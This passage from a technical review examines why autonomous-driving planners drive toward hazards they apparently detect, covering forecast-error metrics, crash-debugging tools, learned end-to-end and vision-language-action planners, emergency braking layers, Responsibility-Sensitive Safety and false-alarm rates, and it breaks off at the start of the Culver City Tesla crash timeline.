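N is the number of road users and error(a) is the usual forecast error for road user a. The sensitivity gₐ measures how much the planning cost changes when a's forecast position shifts slightly, and f turns it into a weight of at least 1. A pedestrian walking along the pavement has a sensitivity near zero, so an error in that forecast gets a weight of about 1, while an error about someone stepping into the road gets a larger weight.

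In one simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts were equally far from the truth. One veered into the ego vehicle's path and had a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other veered away and had 0.21. The true path had 0.57. The weight in this example is 1 plus the amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds the true one, so the first error has a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of 1. (Ivanovic and Pavone describe the first penalty as 25 per cent higher, but on these figures it is 33 per cent higher, and the second is 25 per cent lower.)

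This version of the formula has a serious weakness for judging missed hazards because it gives no extra weight to the forecast that veers away from the car's path, which could lead the car to carry on toward a real collision. Using the absolute difference would correct this. The weights would then be 1.36 for the missed hazard and 1.33 for the false alarm, the forecast that veers into the car's path and would cause needless braking.

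To avoid favouring any one planner, Ivanovic and Pavone fitted a cost function to human driving in the nuScenes recordings. The fitted function gave a weight of 11.9 to being close to another road user now and only 0.24 to being close to where one is forecast to be within the next three seconds. Human drivers usually act early enough that the recordings contain few predicted collisions to learn from, and the two terms partly measure the same thing, so the low second weight doesn't show that drivers hardly look ahead. But a planner that used these weights would react much more to a nearby car than to a forecast collision.

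A metric like this can't detect the failure in the cyclist case. A perfect forecast has zero error, so its weighted error is also zero, even when the planner ignores the forecast.

### Automated tools and crashes with several causes

Reading logs by hand is slow because driving software can produce thousands of messages a minute. Shaw and colleagues searched for work on debugging automated cars up to early 2025 and found only 15 papers that met their criteria. Two tools from 2024 show the main approaches. ACAV takes a recording of an accident, discards the parts irrelevant to the crash, and checks the remaining events against safety rules to find those that contributed. ROCAS reruns the accident in simulation, changing the traffic and the software's internal state together, to find which road user triggered the crash and which module's output first differed from its output in a safe run.

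Shaw and colleagues also describe a 2021 method that varies the parameters of a planner's cost function to find those linked to a failure. They consider planning a good place to look. A 2020 study of 499 bugs in Autoware and Apollo, another open-source driving system, found that failures were often concentrated in planning. Repairs were seldom simple and changed 104 lines of code on average, so bugs that an engineer can fix by changing one weight are probably not typical.

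The closest thing to an automatic test for an ignored forecast comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*. Their tool looks for simulated crashes in which only one module made errors. It compares perception and forecasts with what really happened in the simulator, but it judges the planner against the car's own forecasts:

planning error = Σₙ Σₖ overlap(planned position at step k, forecast position of road user n at step k)

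The overlap is 1 if the two positions collide and 0 if they don't. Any total above zero means the planner chose a path through a place where the software expected somebody to be. In tests on Pylot, a research driving system, MoDitector produced about 217 crashes with a single faulty module, and the planner was the faulty module in about 72 of them.

The tool deliberately searched for failures of each module in turn, so that third doesn't estimate how often planners cause crashes. The test also counts an overlap as a planner error even if every candidate path would have hit something. It would need a probability threshold if the system forecast several paths for each road user. But combined with a check on whether the collision was avoidable, this comparison would be a quick way to search a company's logs for cars that drove toward collisions they had forecast.

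Wang and colleagues also show why an error in the log isn't enough to explain a crash. They took 100 simulated drives that had ended safely and disturbed the output of one module at a time. Random errors of up to 0.1 m in the forecast positions made about 1 per cent of the drives fail, while errors of up to 0.5 m made 17 per cent fail and errors of up to 1 m made 45 per cent fail. Most small errors therefore do no harm, so engineers who find one shortly before an impact still have to correct it and rerun the scene to see whether it caused the crash.

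The latest tools use language models to do some of the analysis. *CorrectAD* (2025) gives a model six camera views of a crash and the path planned by an end-to-end neural network, and asks whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision. Those options leave out cases where the planner had accurate information about the scene but chose a bad path. Seegers and colleagues' system is more useful for diagnosis. It gives several AI agents the same timeline of an incident, has each analyse it by a different method, and ranks an explanation higher when several agents reach it independently. If the person who reported the failure suggested a cause, the system shows the suggestion to only one agent so that it doesn't mislead the rest.

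On 12 past incidents at Volvo, the system placed the faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 cases, compared with 8 for a single agent. It cost a median of $8.69 per incident, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. One expert accepted one of the top three explanations in nine cases, and the other did so in only four. In three cases, the system found the right file but neither expert accepted its explanation. For a car that ignored a forecast, the right file might contain both the cost weights and the code that generates candidates, so finding it would not show which of them failed. The trucks' typical failures, such as stopping unexpectedly, are also quite different from driving on toward a hazard.

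Crashes with several causes are a problem for all these methods, and such crashes seem to be common. Wang and colleagues ran two older testing tools on Pylot for six hours each, without targeting any particular module. In 47 of the 98 crashes found by one tool and 190 of the 265 found by the other, either more than one module was at fault or the tests could not single one out.

Correcting one module at a time can then mislead engineers in two ways. If a crash needed two faults together, correcting either one prevents it, and the engineers may blame whichever they corrected first. DVCA, for example, replaces perception before forecasting and stops at the first replacement that works. If each fault was enough to cause the crash alone, correcting only one doesn't prevent it, and the engineers may wrongly rule out both modules. Suppose the invented car also had a brake fault that delayed every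 command by four seconds. Raising the collision weight would make the planner brake at 3.0 seconds, but the car would still hit the cyclist. Repairing only the brakes would not prevent the crash, because the planner would still hold speed.

The engineers would have to make both changes in the same run to see the car stop. With four replaceable modules, they can easily simulate all 16 combinations. Adding a corrected set of planner weights doubles that to 32.

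## Learned planners: hazards that are represented but not acted on

Engineers can find a faulty module only if the software has modules whose outputs they can read and replace. Many newer planners are neural networks that turn camera images into a trajectory, with no list of cost terms to show why the car didn't brake. The network's internal signals may still contain information about a hazard, even if that information has little effect on the plan.

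### A plan without a cost to read

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a typical design. The last part of the network, the planning head, takes in the navigation command, the car's current speed and features of the scene. It passes them through eight layers and outputs 15 positions, one every 0.2 seconds for the next three seconds.

Engineers usually train such a network by imitation. They show it recordings of human driving and adjust its internal parameters to reduce the average distance between the planned and the human positions:

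L = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖planned position at t − human position at t‖

Some developers train planners with a penalty for plans that pass too close to the recorded path of another road user. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CATPlan*, studied two research planners trained this way, UniAD and VAD. They point out that the penalty does not depend on speed, a weakness it shares with the fixed collision charge. The penalty also applies only during training, so when the car is driving, the planning network outputs a trajectory without calculating a collision penalty.

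An engineer therefore can't multiply the penalty by ten and recompute the decision, as they could with a written cost function. They can only retrain the network, or change its inputs or internal signals and see whether the plan changes.

### Few emergencies to learn from

Imitation learning gives rare events very little influence on training. Suppose one training clip in 100,000 contains an emergency stop, and a network that ignores the hazard plans a path ending 20 m from where the human driver stopped. This adds only 0.2 mm to the average error across all clips, so learning to make that stop barely improves the network's training score.

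In a 2026 project, students at Carnegie Mellon University found that hard braking was even rarer in the training data of a planner called RAP. The hardest braking in 103,173 recorded scenes was 4.84 m/s², and there were no emergency stops. The students inserted jaywalking pedestrians into the front camera images of 144 scenes at each of several speeds. RAP planned to stop in time in 48.6 per cent of scenes at 3 m/s (11 km/h), in 7.6 per cent at 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) and almost never at 13.1 m/s (47 km/h).

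The project concludes that RAP can't produce a hard stop from images alone because its training data contained none. That may explain the results at higher speeds, but a car travelling at 3 m/s can stop in 2.25 m by braking at a gentle 2 m/s², and the training data did include braking of that strength. The low-speed failures are more likely to have occurred because the recordings contained few pedestrians close in front of the car, so RAP did not learn to brake for them, even gently. RAP also responded more often to groups of pedestrians than to single ones (29.5 per cent against 12.8 per cent), which suggests that the size of the visible obstacle mattered.

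A planner could be trained on crashes, but a recording of a crash doesn't show how to avoid it. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) used their CollisionGen software to turn written descriptions into 53,510 simulated traffic scenes. They kept only the 1,902 in which the vehicles obeyed the lanes, the ego vehicle crashed and at least one trajectory from a fixed list would have avoided the crash. They used 1,702 of these scenes for training and 200 for testing.

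Their training method, SafeFusion, uses a simulator to score every trajectory on the list for safety, progress and comfort. The network learns to predict those scores instead of imitating a driver. The table gives the results on the 200 test scenes. The best possible score is 1.

| Planner | Overall score | Score for avoiding at-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation (PlanTF) | 0.147 | 0.280 |
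| Rule-based (PDM-Closed) | 0.283 | 0.400 |
| Imitation plus simulator scores | 0.266 | 0.480 |
| Simulator scores only | 0.336 | 0.530 |
| Simulator scores plus collision data (SafeFusion) | 0.415 | 0.625 |

Nearly half of the overall improvement from 0.266 to 0.415 came from dropping imitation, and the rest came with the collision data. The score on ordinary driving hardly changed (from 0.831 to 0.832). Comfort in the dangerous scenes fell from 0.375 to 0.175, as expected of a car that brakes and swerves more.

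SafeFusion received the exact positions of the other vehicles, so missed detections can't explain its remaining crashes. However, the same generator produced the training and test scenes, and the other vehicles followed fixed paths. The improvement may be smaller for kinds of crashes that the generator doesn't produce.

### Continuing at the current speed

Human drivers mostly stay near their current speed, so a network can imitate them well by extending the car's recent motion, with little use of the camera images. This shortcut works on nearly all the training data but fails when the road ahead requires the car to change its motion.

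RAP shows signs of continuing the car's current motion regardless of the hazard. When the Carnegie Mellon students changed the network's input to indicate that the car was already braking at 2 m/s², the share of successful stops at 3 m/s rose from 48.6 to 96.5 per cent. They took this as evidence that RAP could stop. But a network that only continued the braking would stop within 2.25 m whether or not there was a pedestrian. To separate the two explanations, the students would have to repeat the test with the same braking input and an empty road.

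In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) driving model from NVIDIA that takes in camera images, writes a short explanation of what the car should do and then generates a trajectory. They used pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 m ahead. With the obstacle present, 58.1 per cent of the planned trajectories ran into it.

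Some of those collisions were unavoidable because a large vehicle 8 m ahead left no room to stop, so the researchers also let the model drive in closed loop. They used 24 reconstructed real scenes in which the car had to brake to avoid the vehicle ahead, and made that vehicle stop. Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s compared with its drive behind a moving vehicle, but still hit the stopped one in 13 of the 24 scenes. In a separate test with an obstacle in the lane, braking at 1.4 m/s² or less would have been enough to avoid a collision at the critical moments.

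Removing the record of the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appears, because even a very good planner needs the car's speed to work out where the car will be in six seconds, and its plan would change greatly without it.

The comparison on 273 recorded scenes has a similar weakness. The distance the model planned to travel correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to a stationary object ahead (0.01). However, most of those objects were vehicles parked at the kerb that did not require braking, so a good planner would have little need to adjust for their distance. The closed-loop crashes are stronger evidence because the correct response in them was to stop.

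Cercola and colleagues then tested whether the model was able to brake. Alpamayo-1.5 generates a trajectory by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. The researchers left the network unchanged but added a push to every step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Δt · v(xₖ) − η · ∇E(xₖ)

Here xₖ is the unfinished trajectory, v is the network's correction and Δt is the step size. E is a penalty that rises if the trajectory passes a safe stopping point, and η sets how strongly the penalty changes the trajectory. In effect, this restores an explicit cost term to the planner. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the penalty reduced the share of plans that ran into it from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, and the number of closed-loop crashes from 13 to zero.

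The network could therefore produce a braking plan, so an inability to do so can't explain the crashes. However, the guided car was very cautious, typically leaving a gap of 18 m to the stopped vehicle. The penalty was also always on in the closed-loop test, whereas a real car would have to decide when to apply it.

### Forecasts that do not bind the plan

Many learned planners still forecast the paths of other road users. UniAD and VAD do this in one part of the network and plan in another, and the two parts exchange learned features. Training encourages the plan to avoid other road users, but the design doesn't force it to avoid the paths that the same network has forecast. *MAP* (2025) argues that planners also don't make full or correct use of the road maps that such networks draw.

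In one simulated scene, UniAD detected a vehicle approaching from the side and still planned to go straight ahead into a collision. Xiong and colleagues built an add-on module, CATPlan, to catch such plans before the car carries them out. It uses the internal features behind the plan and the forecasts to estimate whether the plan would incur the collision penalty used in training. They compared CATPlan with a simpler check that measures how close the plan comes to the network's own forecast paths.

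| Test | Check against the network's own forecasts | CATPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated dangerous scenes | 49 | 71 |
| Recorded driving, UniAD | 56 | 80 |
| Recorded driving, VAD | 61 | 92 |

Each score is the percentage chance that the method rates a randomly chosen colliding plan as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one, so 50 is no better than guessing. In the simulated scenes, checking plans against the network's own forecasts was useless.

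This result casts doubt on the idea that these planners ignore collisions they have forecast. If checking plans against the forecasts can't separate colliding plans from safe ones, many of the collisions were probably never in the forecasts. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the forecast positions were inaccurate and their probabilities unreliable. The check was also crude, since it assumed the same spread of uncertainty around every road user. Counting the plans that crossed a confidently forecast path would be a better test of whether planners ignore their forecasts.

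When UniAD failed to detect a bus directly ahead, CATPlan failed to flag the danger too. On UniAD's recorded drives, a setting that detected half of the collisions also produced about two false alarms for every correct one. CATPlan scored almost perfectly when the training and test scenes came from the same recorded drive, so it may partly have learned to recognise places.

### What a probe can show

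A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal features to find out what information they contain. Cercola and colleagues trained one to tell the simulated scenes with an obstacle from the matching empty ones, and it scored 99.8 on the scale used for CATPlan. Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 m ahead, the model's planned path ran into it.

The probe rules out the explanation that the obstacle left no trace in the network, but it does not show that the network forecast a collision. A classifier trained on the raw camera images could probably separate the same pairs of scenes, even though the images contain no forecast. The researchers trained the probe to find this information, but the planner may never have learned to use it. Cercola and colleagues accept this and treat the probe only as evidence that the information was available.

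This probe was trained to detect whether an obstacle was present, but forecasting a collision also requires the obstacle's future position and the car's own path. The probe stopped working in a second simulator with more realistic images. After retraining, it could tell a vehicle from an empty road more easily than a stopped vehicle from a moving one. That second distinction determines whether a car following another needs to brake, so the hazard may have been less clearly represented than the score of 99.8 suggests.

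The evidence that RAP detects traffic signs but ignores them is weaker still. When the Carnegie Mellon students inserted stop signs, speed limits and school-zone signs into the images, the planned path hardly changed. The network's features changed visibly, so the students concluded that RAP detects signs without acting on them. But almost any change to an image changes its features. To show that RAP represents stop signs specifically, the students would need a probe that identifies them in new scenes and distinguishes them from other red objects. Their explanation for why the path hardly changed is convincing, though, because the simplified drawings used to train RAP left out traffic signs.

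Information can also be present in a form that the planner can't use. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) took the signal meant for the planner from successive depths of a driving model, numbered 0 to 32, and fed each version to the unchanged planner. In most types of scene, half of the total reduction in trajectory error had not occurred until depth 15, and the error was lowest at the final depth. Detecting a pedestrian with a probe at depth 5 is therefore weak evidence about what reaches the planner.

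Researchers can get closer to an answer by changing the hazard and observing how the plan changes, as Cercola and colleagues did with their paired scenes. This shows how much the hazard influences the plan, but it can't reveal a forecast that the network never outputs. The crashes in their study fit the description "represented but not acted on", but unlike the last 1.2 seconds of the Tempe crash, they are not proven cases of a planner ignoring a predicted collision.

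### Stated reasons and planned trajectories

VLA models output their reasoning as text, which seems to offer a way around this problem. If a model outputs "stop for the pedestrian" but plans to hold its speed, it has apparently recognised the hazard and failed to act on it. The text and the planned trajectory often disagree. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models on unusual scenes such as accidents and road closures. Depending on the model, the trajectory matched all the steering and speed actions in the text in only 3 to 50 per cent of scenes. For NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 2, the figure was 14 per cent.

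Eight of the ten models scored higher when Wagner and colleagues converted their written actions directly into trajectories. The exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, the two best planners in the test, whose own trajectories were usually better than their stated actions. A mismatch between a model's written action and its trajectory therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

Some mismatches also come from how researchers measure them. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) checked whether a model that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. Alpamayo-1.5 did so in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. But Alpamayo's text often announces a "nudge", a brief sideways movement around an obstacle. A car that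 nudges left and then returns to the middle of its lane can fail this test even though it did what the text announced.

Agreement between a model's explanation and its planned path doesn't prove that the explanation guides the car. Manalu and colleagues edited the models' explanations, for example by reversing the decision, and measured how much more the path moved than it did after a rewording that kept the meaning. AutoVLA's path changed more when they deleted the text or replaced it with filler than when they changed its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to meaning, but even the strongest edit moved its path only 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did.

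*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found a stronger effect. On an empty simulated road, replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text with a warning about a car ahead made the vehicle travel 20 m less in 5.9 seconds. A third model, ORION, usually acted in line with its text, but a braking explanation slowed it just as much when the words were shuffled. Repeating the word "depicts" slowed it nearly twice as much as the original explanation.

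The two findings on Alpamayo 1.5 are compatible. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images were unfamiliar to the model, which probably made it rely more on the text, and they describe their figures as upper limits. The text may have less influence when the images come from real cameras, as Manalu and colleagues found.

NVIDIA has tried to strengthen the link between a model's written reasoning and its planned movement through training. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a reward that sorts the planned movement into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the reasoning. The model receives 1 point if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA tested this reward on a small version of the model, along with separate rewards for sound reasoning and safety.

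| Training | Agreement between text and trajectory | Close encounters with other road users |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and agreement rewards | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With reasoning, agreement and safety rewards | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning, the model's written reasoning improved but matched its driving plan less closely. Adding a reward for agreement between the two corrected this but did not reduce close encounters, which fell clearly only when NVIDIA also penalized collisions. A model can earn the agreement reward by accurately describing a dangerous plan, although the reasoning reward discourages that.

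Checking whether a model's text agrees with its trajectory is harder while the car is driving than in training. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that the text refers to objects in the scene, such as a vehicle to follow, while the trajectory is a list of coordinates. A monitor must translate between the two to find a contradiction. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) tests a more direct use of language, in which a model lists checkable facts, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, and software uses them to filter the planner's candidate trajectories. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), existing methods mostly encourage agreement, and guarantees still depend mainly on rule-based software outside the learned planner.

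### The case for learned planners

A readable cost function does not guarantee safe driving. Biswas and colleagues' planner had one but still crashed often in difficult tests when its weights came from ordinary traffic. On the collision scenes of Wang, Lan and colleagues, the rule-based PDM-Closed did worse than the learned SafeFusion. Learned planners can also pick up cues that a chain of modules would discard, such as small movements that reveal a driver's intentions.

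Closed-loop results are improving too. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo-R1 in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The model had a close encounter in 3 per cent of them, compared with 4 per cent for a version without written reasoning, and left the road in 11 per cent, compared with 17 per cent. The difference in close encounters is well within the margin of error.

*GGDriver* (2026) addresses the weak connection between hazards and plans. Before ranking candidate trajectories, its network reprocesses the parts of the camera images that each trajectory would pass through, so a pedestrian in the car's path should affect the score of the trajectory that would hit them. The paper reports a driving score of 72.18 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test, but that score covers the whole drive and doesn't show how often the car braked for such a pedestrian.

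Overall scores can hide this failure. Alpamayo-R1 had few close encounters in NVIDIA's tests, yet its successor hit a stopped vehicle in more than half of the scenes where Cercola and colleagues made braking necessary. In NVIDIA's tests, the other road users repeated their movements from real drives, which a human driver had already handled safely. Cercola and colleagues changed what the vehicle ahead did, so continuing as before was no longer safe. They also searched the nuScenes recordings for moments when a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found so few that a planner could fail at every one and still have a good average score.

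## Emergency braking that overrides the planner, and its false alarms

An obvious remedy for planners that keep driving toward a hazard is a collision checker that can override the planner and brake. The checker doesn't depend on the weights in a cost function or on how many emergencies were in a neural network's training data. But engineers still have to decide how close and how certain a collision must be before the checker takes over. If it brakes too late, it can't prevent the crash, but if it triggers too easily, the car brakes hard for hazards that don't exist, which is called phantom braking.

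### Braking at a fixed time to collision

The simplest rule uses the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 15 m/s toward a stationary truck 30 m away has a time to collision of two seconds. The layer brakes when this figure falls below a threshold, T. If the car can decelerate at a, it can stop for a stationary obstacle from any speed up to

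v = 2aT

This rearranges the earlier formula for a planning horizon. With a two-second threshold and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is 32 m/s (115 km/h). A one-second threshold halves it to 16 m/s (58 km/h), and any delay in the brakes lowers it further.

Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested a rule of this kind on two planners, the rule-based PDM-Closed and a version of the learned planner FlowDrive. Both already had an emergency check, but it worked only below 5 m/s (18 km/h) and braked at 4.05 m/s². At 30 km/h, a collision forecast one second ahead would not trigger it. The new check applies at every speed and rejects any trajectory that would cause a collision within two seconds. If it rejects both planners' trajectories, the car brakes at 8 m/s².

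| Version, tested in 1,118 simulated scenarios | Collisions the car caused | Time steps with emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, original check | 25 | 0.16% |
| FlowDrive, original check | 25 | 0.29% |
| Both planners, no check | 40 | – |
| PDM-Closed, new check | 17 | 0.14% |
| FlowDrive, new check | 15 | 0.31% |
| Both planners, new check | 16 | 0.12% |

With both planners running, the check prevented more than half of the collisions. At least one planner's trajectory failed the check in 0.70 per cent of time steps, but the other planner usually had an acceptable alternative, so emergency braking was rare. Le Large and colleagues attribute ten of the 16 remaining collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash. Another four came from perception errors and from the check's simple forecast, which assumes that every road user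 keeps a constant velocity. The researchers do not report how many of the emergency stops were needless.

Time to collision also misses some dangers. *RCMS* (Tariq, Isele and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car following another very closely at the same speed. The time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the rear car will crash if the front car brakes suddenly.

A braking layer must also work out which objects are in the car's way. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer built for a research vehicle, with its own lidar and independent control of the brakes. It receives only the planned path from the main software and uses it to mark out the corridor that the car's body will sweep. An object that blocks the corridor within stopping distance triggers the brakes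 after two consecutive scans, or at once if it is very close and wide. Once the layer has tracked an object reliably, it brakes if, on three scans in a row, the deceleration needed reaches the 7.5 m/s² available or the last moment to brake has almost arrived. At ten scans a second, waiting for confirmation delays braking by 0.1 or 0.2 seconds, far less than the one second for which Uber's software suppressed braking in Tempe.

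The shape of the corridor strongly affected whether obstacles were detected in time. In simulated drives at up to 30 km/h, Pan and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle at the outer edge of the car's path. A simpler, parallelogram-shaped zone always detected the obstacle, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1 per cent of runs. A strip traced by the car's rear corners missed it in 57.7 per cent of runs. The full corridor detected every obstacle in time.

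### A safe stop always in reserve

Formal methods don't wait for a forecast collision. They let the car proceed only while it has a proven way to stay safe. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe a method that checks each new plan while the car is driving:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do.
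2. The software calculates every place those road users could reach by any legal movement, however unlikely.
3. It finds the last moment at which the car could leave the proposed trajectory and still avoid all of those places.
4. From that moment, it plans an emergency trajectory to a state in which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. The car follows the new plan only if steps 3 and 4 succeed. Otherwise it keeps to the last plan that passed, including that plan's emergency trajectory.

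Suppose a car in the next lane has a 5 per cent chance of moving into the autonomous car's lane. A planner with a cost function may score driving on as the best option, even if that leaves the autonomous car no room to avoid a collision when the other car does move. Online verification also lets the autonomous car drive on, but only to the last point at which it could still avoid the other car. That limit doesn't depend on the probability, and the planner's cost function can't override it.

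Pek and Althoff tested the method on recorded city traffic and on a BMW 7 Series, including with random steering and acceleration commands instead of a sensible plan. They conclude that it could drastically reduce accidents without making the car overly cautious. Intervening at the last possible moment helps, because many threats will have disappeared by then. But the guarantee assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view. It also initially assumes that road users obey traffic rules, although the forecast can adapt to someone who is already breaking one. This initial assumption doesn't cover a pedestrian thrown into the lane by another car, as happened in San Francisco.

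Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Intel's Mobileye proposed, uses simpler calculations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car may accelerate or brake as it likes while it keeps a safe distance. If the distance becomes too short, the car must carry out a fixed "proper response", such as braking, within a set reaction time. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) gives the formula for the distance to a vehicle ahead:

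d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

Here v_r is the speed of the car behind, v_f is the speed of the vehicle in front and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min, while the vehicle in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

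If both vehicles travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. The rule therefore requires a response at 39 m even if the forecast does not show the vehicle in front braking.

The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. It falls to about 13 m if the car behind can also brake at 8 m/s². If that car is on ice and can brake at only 2 m/s², while the vehicle in front has reached dry road, the distance is about 95 m. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that assuming the worst case everywhere would produce a car that few people want to use. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), these assumptions set the balance between safety and usefulness, so somebody using RSS still has to make a choice much like setting weights in a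 cost function.

RSS also sets a minimum distance to the side. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too short, so the car doesn't brake for every vehicle alongside it. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, acknowledges that the required responses can be harsh on passengers. Pek and Althoff object that RSS assumes other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not.

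A safety rule also has to be able to override the planner. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a simulated encounter in which animals crossed the road and an RSS monitor requested braking. The software scored the planner's trajectory higher than that request, so the car drove on, braked later and still collided. A system that enforced a stop avoided the animals. In a second encounter, with a pedestrian in the lane, the RSS version stopped in time. A braking request that has to outscore the planner's trajectory is in effect one more term in the cost function, though two scenes can't show how often such requests are rejected.

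### A mode that takes over when risk is high

Emergency braking is sometimes the wrong response. Tariq and colleagues simulated a motorway on which a vehicle swerved in front of the ego vehicle while another followed close behind. The ego vehicle was hit from behind if it braked hard, and hit the swerving vehicle if it carried on. Their crash mitigation system, RCMS, can steer and accelerate as well as brake.

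RCMS measures risk in two ways. The first is how close the ego vehicle is to another vehicle now, which covers close following even when the time to collision is infinite. The second is the time until the two vehicles will be closest together if they keep their present directions and speeds, which also covers vehicles approaching from the side. RCMS takes over if either measure passes an upper threshold, and returns control only when both have fallen below lower thresholds.

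The gap between the thresholds prevents control from switching rapidly between two systems with different objectives. If RCMS switched on below two seconds and off above two seconds, a reading that wavered between 1.9 and 2.1 would switch it on and off repeatedly, and the car might brake, release and brake again. If RCMS instead switched on below two seconds and off above three, the same wavering would not cause repeated switching. However, the gap also makes false alarms last longer.

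Once active, RCMS plans three seconds ahead and chooses the trajectory with the lowest total risk, giving comfort little weight. It may use the hard shoulder and exceed the speed limit. In the motorway scene, it slowed slightly, steered left onto the shoulder and avoided both vehicles. In another scene, it accelerated from 4 to 7.1 m/s to escape a fast vehicle approaching from behind. Each calculation took at most 0.08 seconds, which is fast enough for use in a car.

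These results cover only three simulated scenes, and the car avoided a collision in all of them, so they don't show how well RCMS reduces the severity of an unavoidable crash. They also don't include a false alarm rate. The RCMS risk formula adds up closeness to other vehicles over time and has no term for impact speed. If every trajectory ended in a collision, the formula could favor one that passes through the other vehicle quickly. Planners that penalize each moment of overlap have the same weakness.

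### Ten false alarms for every real one

Every braking layer has to pick a few emergencies out of an enormous number of ordinary moments. Suppose a layer checks for a collision ten times a second, one check in a million falls in a real emergency, and the layer raises a false alarm on one in 100,000 of the others. A million checks take about 28 hours of driving. In that time, the layer detects the one real emergency and raises about ten false alarms:

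share of alarms that are false = 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91%

About ten of every eleven alarms are false, even though the layer is wrong in 0.001 per cent of its checks. A robotaxi that braked for every alarm would make a needless emergency stop roughly every three hours. Lowering the false alarm rate to one in a million checks would make half of the alarms real, but a stricter threshold usually makes the layer miss some emergencies or respond later.

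A cloud of steam that looks solid in one scan will probably look solid in the next, so waiting for a second alarm before braking rules out fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, two false alarms in a row would occur only once in ten billion pairs of checks.

The layer can be worth using even if a large share of its alarms are false. In this example, braking at every alarm reduces harm overall if the one crash it prevents is worse than ten needless stops. That is very likely if the crash would have hit a pedestrian at 40 km/h, unless needless stops often cause serious crashes.

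The developers of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, chose a milder response, which was to warn the driver. The software already planned the car's speed for the next ten seconds, twenty times a second. It gave a warning if the plan contained much harder braking than the car was currently doing. The developers accepted only one false alarm for every two correct warnings, because drivers stop trusting or turn off a system that warns too often.

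The thresholds were set by running the software on about 6,400 hours of recorded driving. It produced 625 correct warnings and 246 false ones, or one false alarm every 26 hours. A warning counted as correct if the car then braked at 2 m/s² or more. The drivers never heard these warnings, so they had dealt with the hazards unaided. If a driver avoided a real hazard by steering, the warning could be counted as false. The ratio of correct to false warnings is therefore a poor guide to how many crashes the system would prevent. One false alarm every 26 hours is tolerable when the system only beeps, but would be much harder to accept if each one triggered an emergency stop.

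Better information can reduce false alarms without a stricter threshold. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer used lane information from the main driving software to identify falsely detected obstacles as outside the car's lane. In simulation, it made far fewer emergency stops and often just released the throttle instead. Sharing this information makes the layer somewhat less independent, because an error in it can now affect both systems.

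### Culver City: a warning without braking

On 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S was following another vehicle on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. A fire truck attending an earlier crash stood diagonally across the lane ahead. The vehicle in front moved right to pass the truck. With no vehicle left to follow, the Tesla accelerated toward the 80 mph its driver had set and hit the truck at about 31 mph (50 km/h). Nobody was hurt.

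According to NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the car's recorded data show this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What the car registered and did |
|---|---|
| 7 to 4 | Followed the slowing vehicle ahead at about 21 mph |
| 4 to 3 | The vehicle ahead left the lane |
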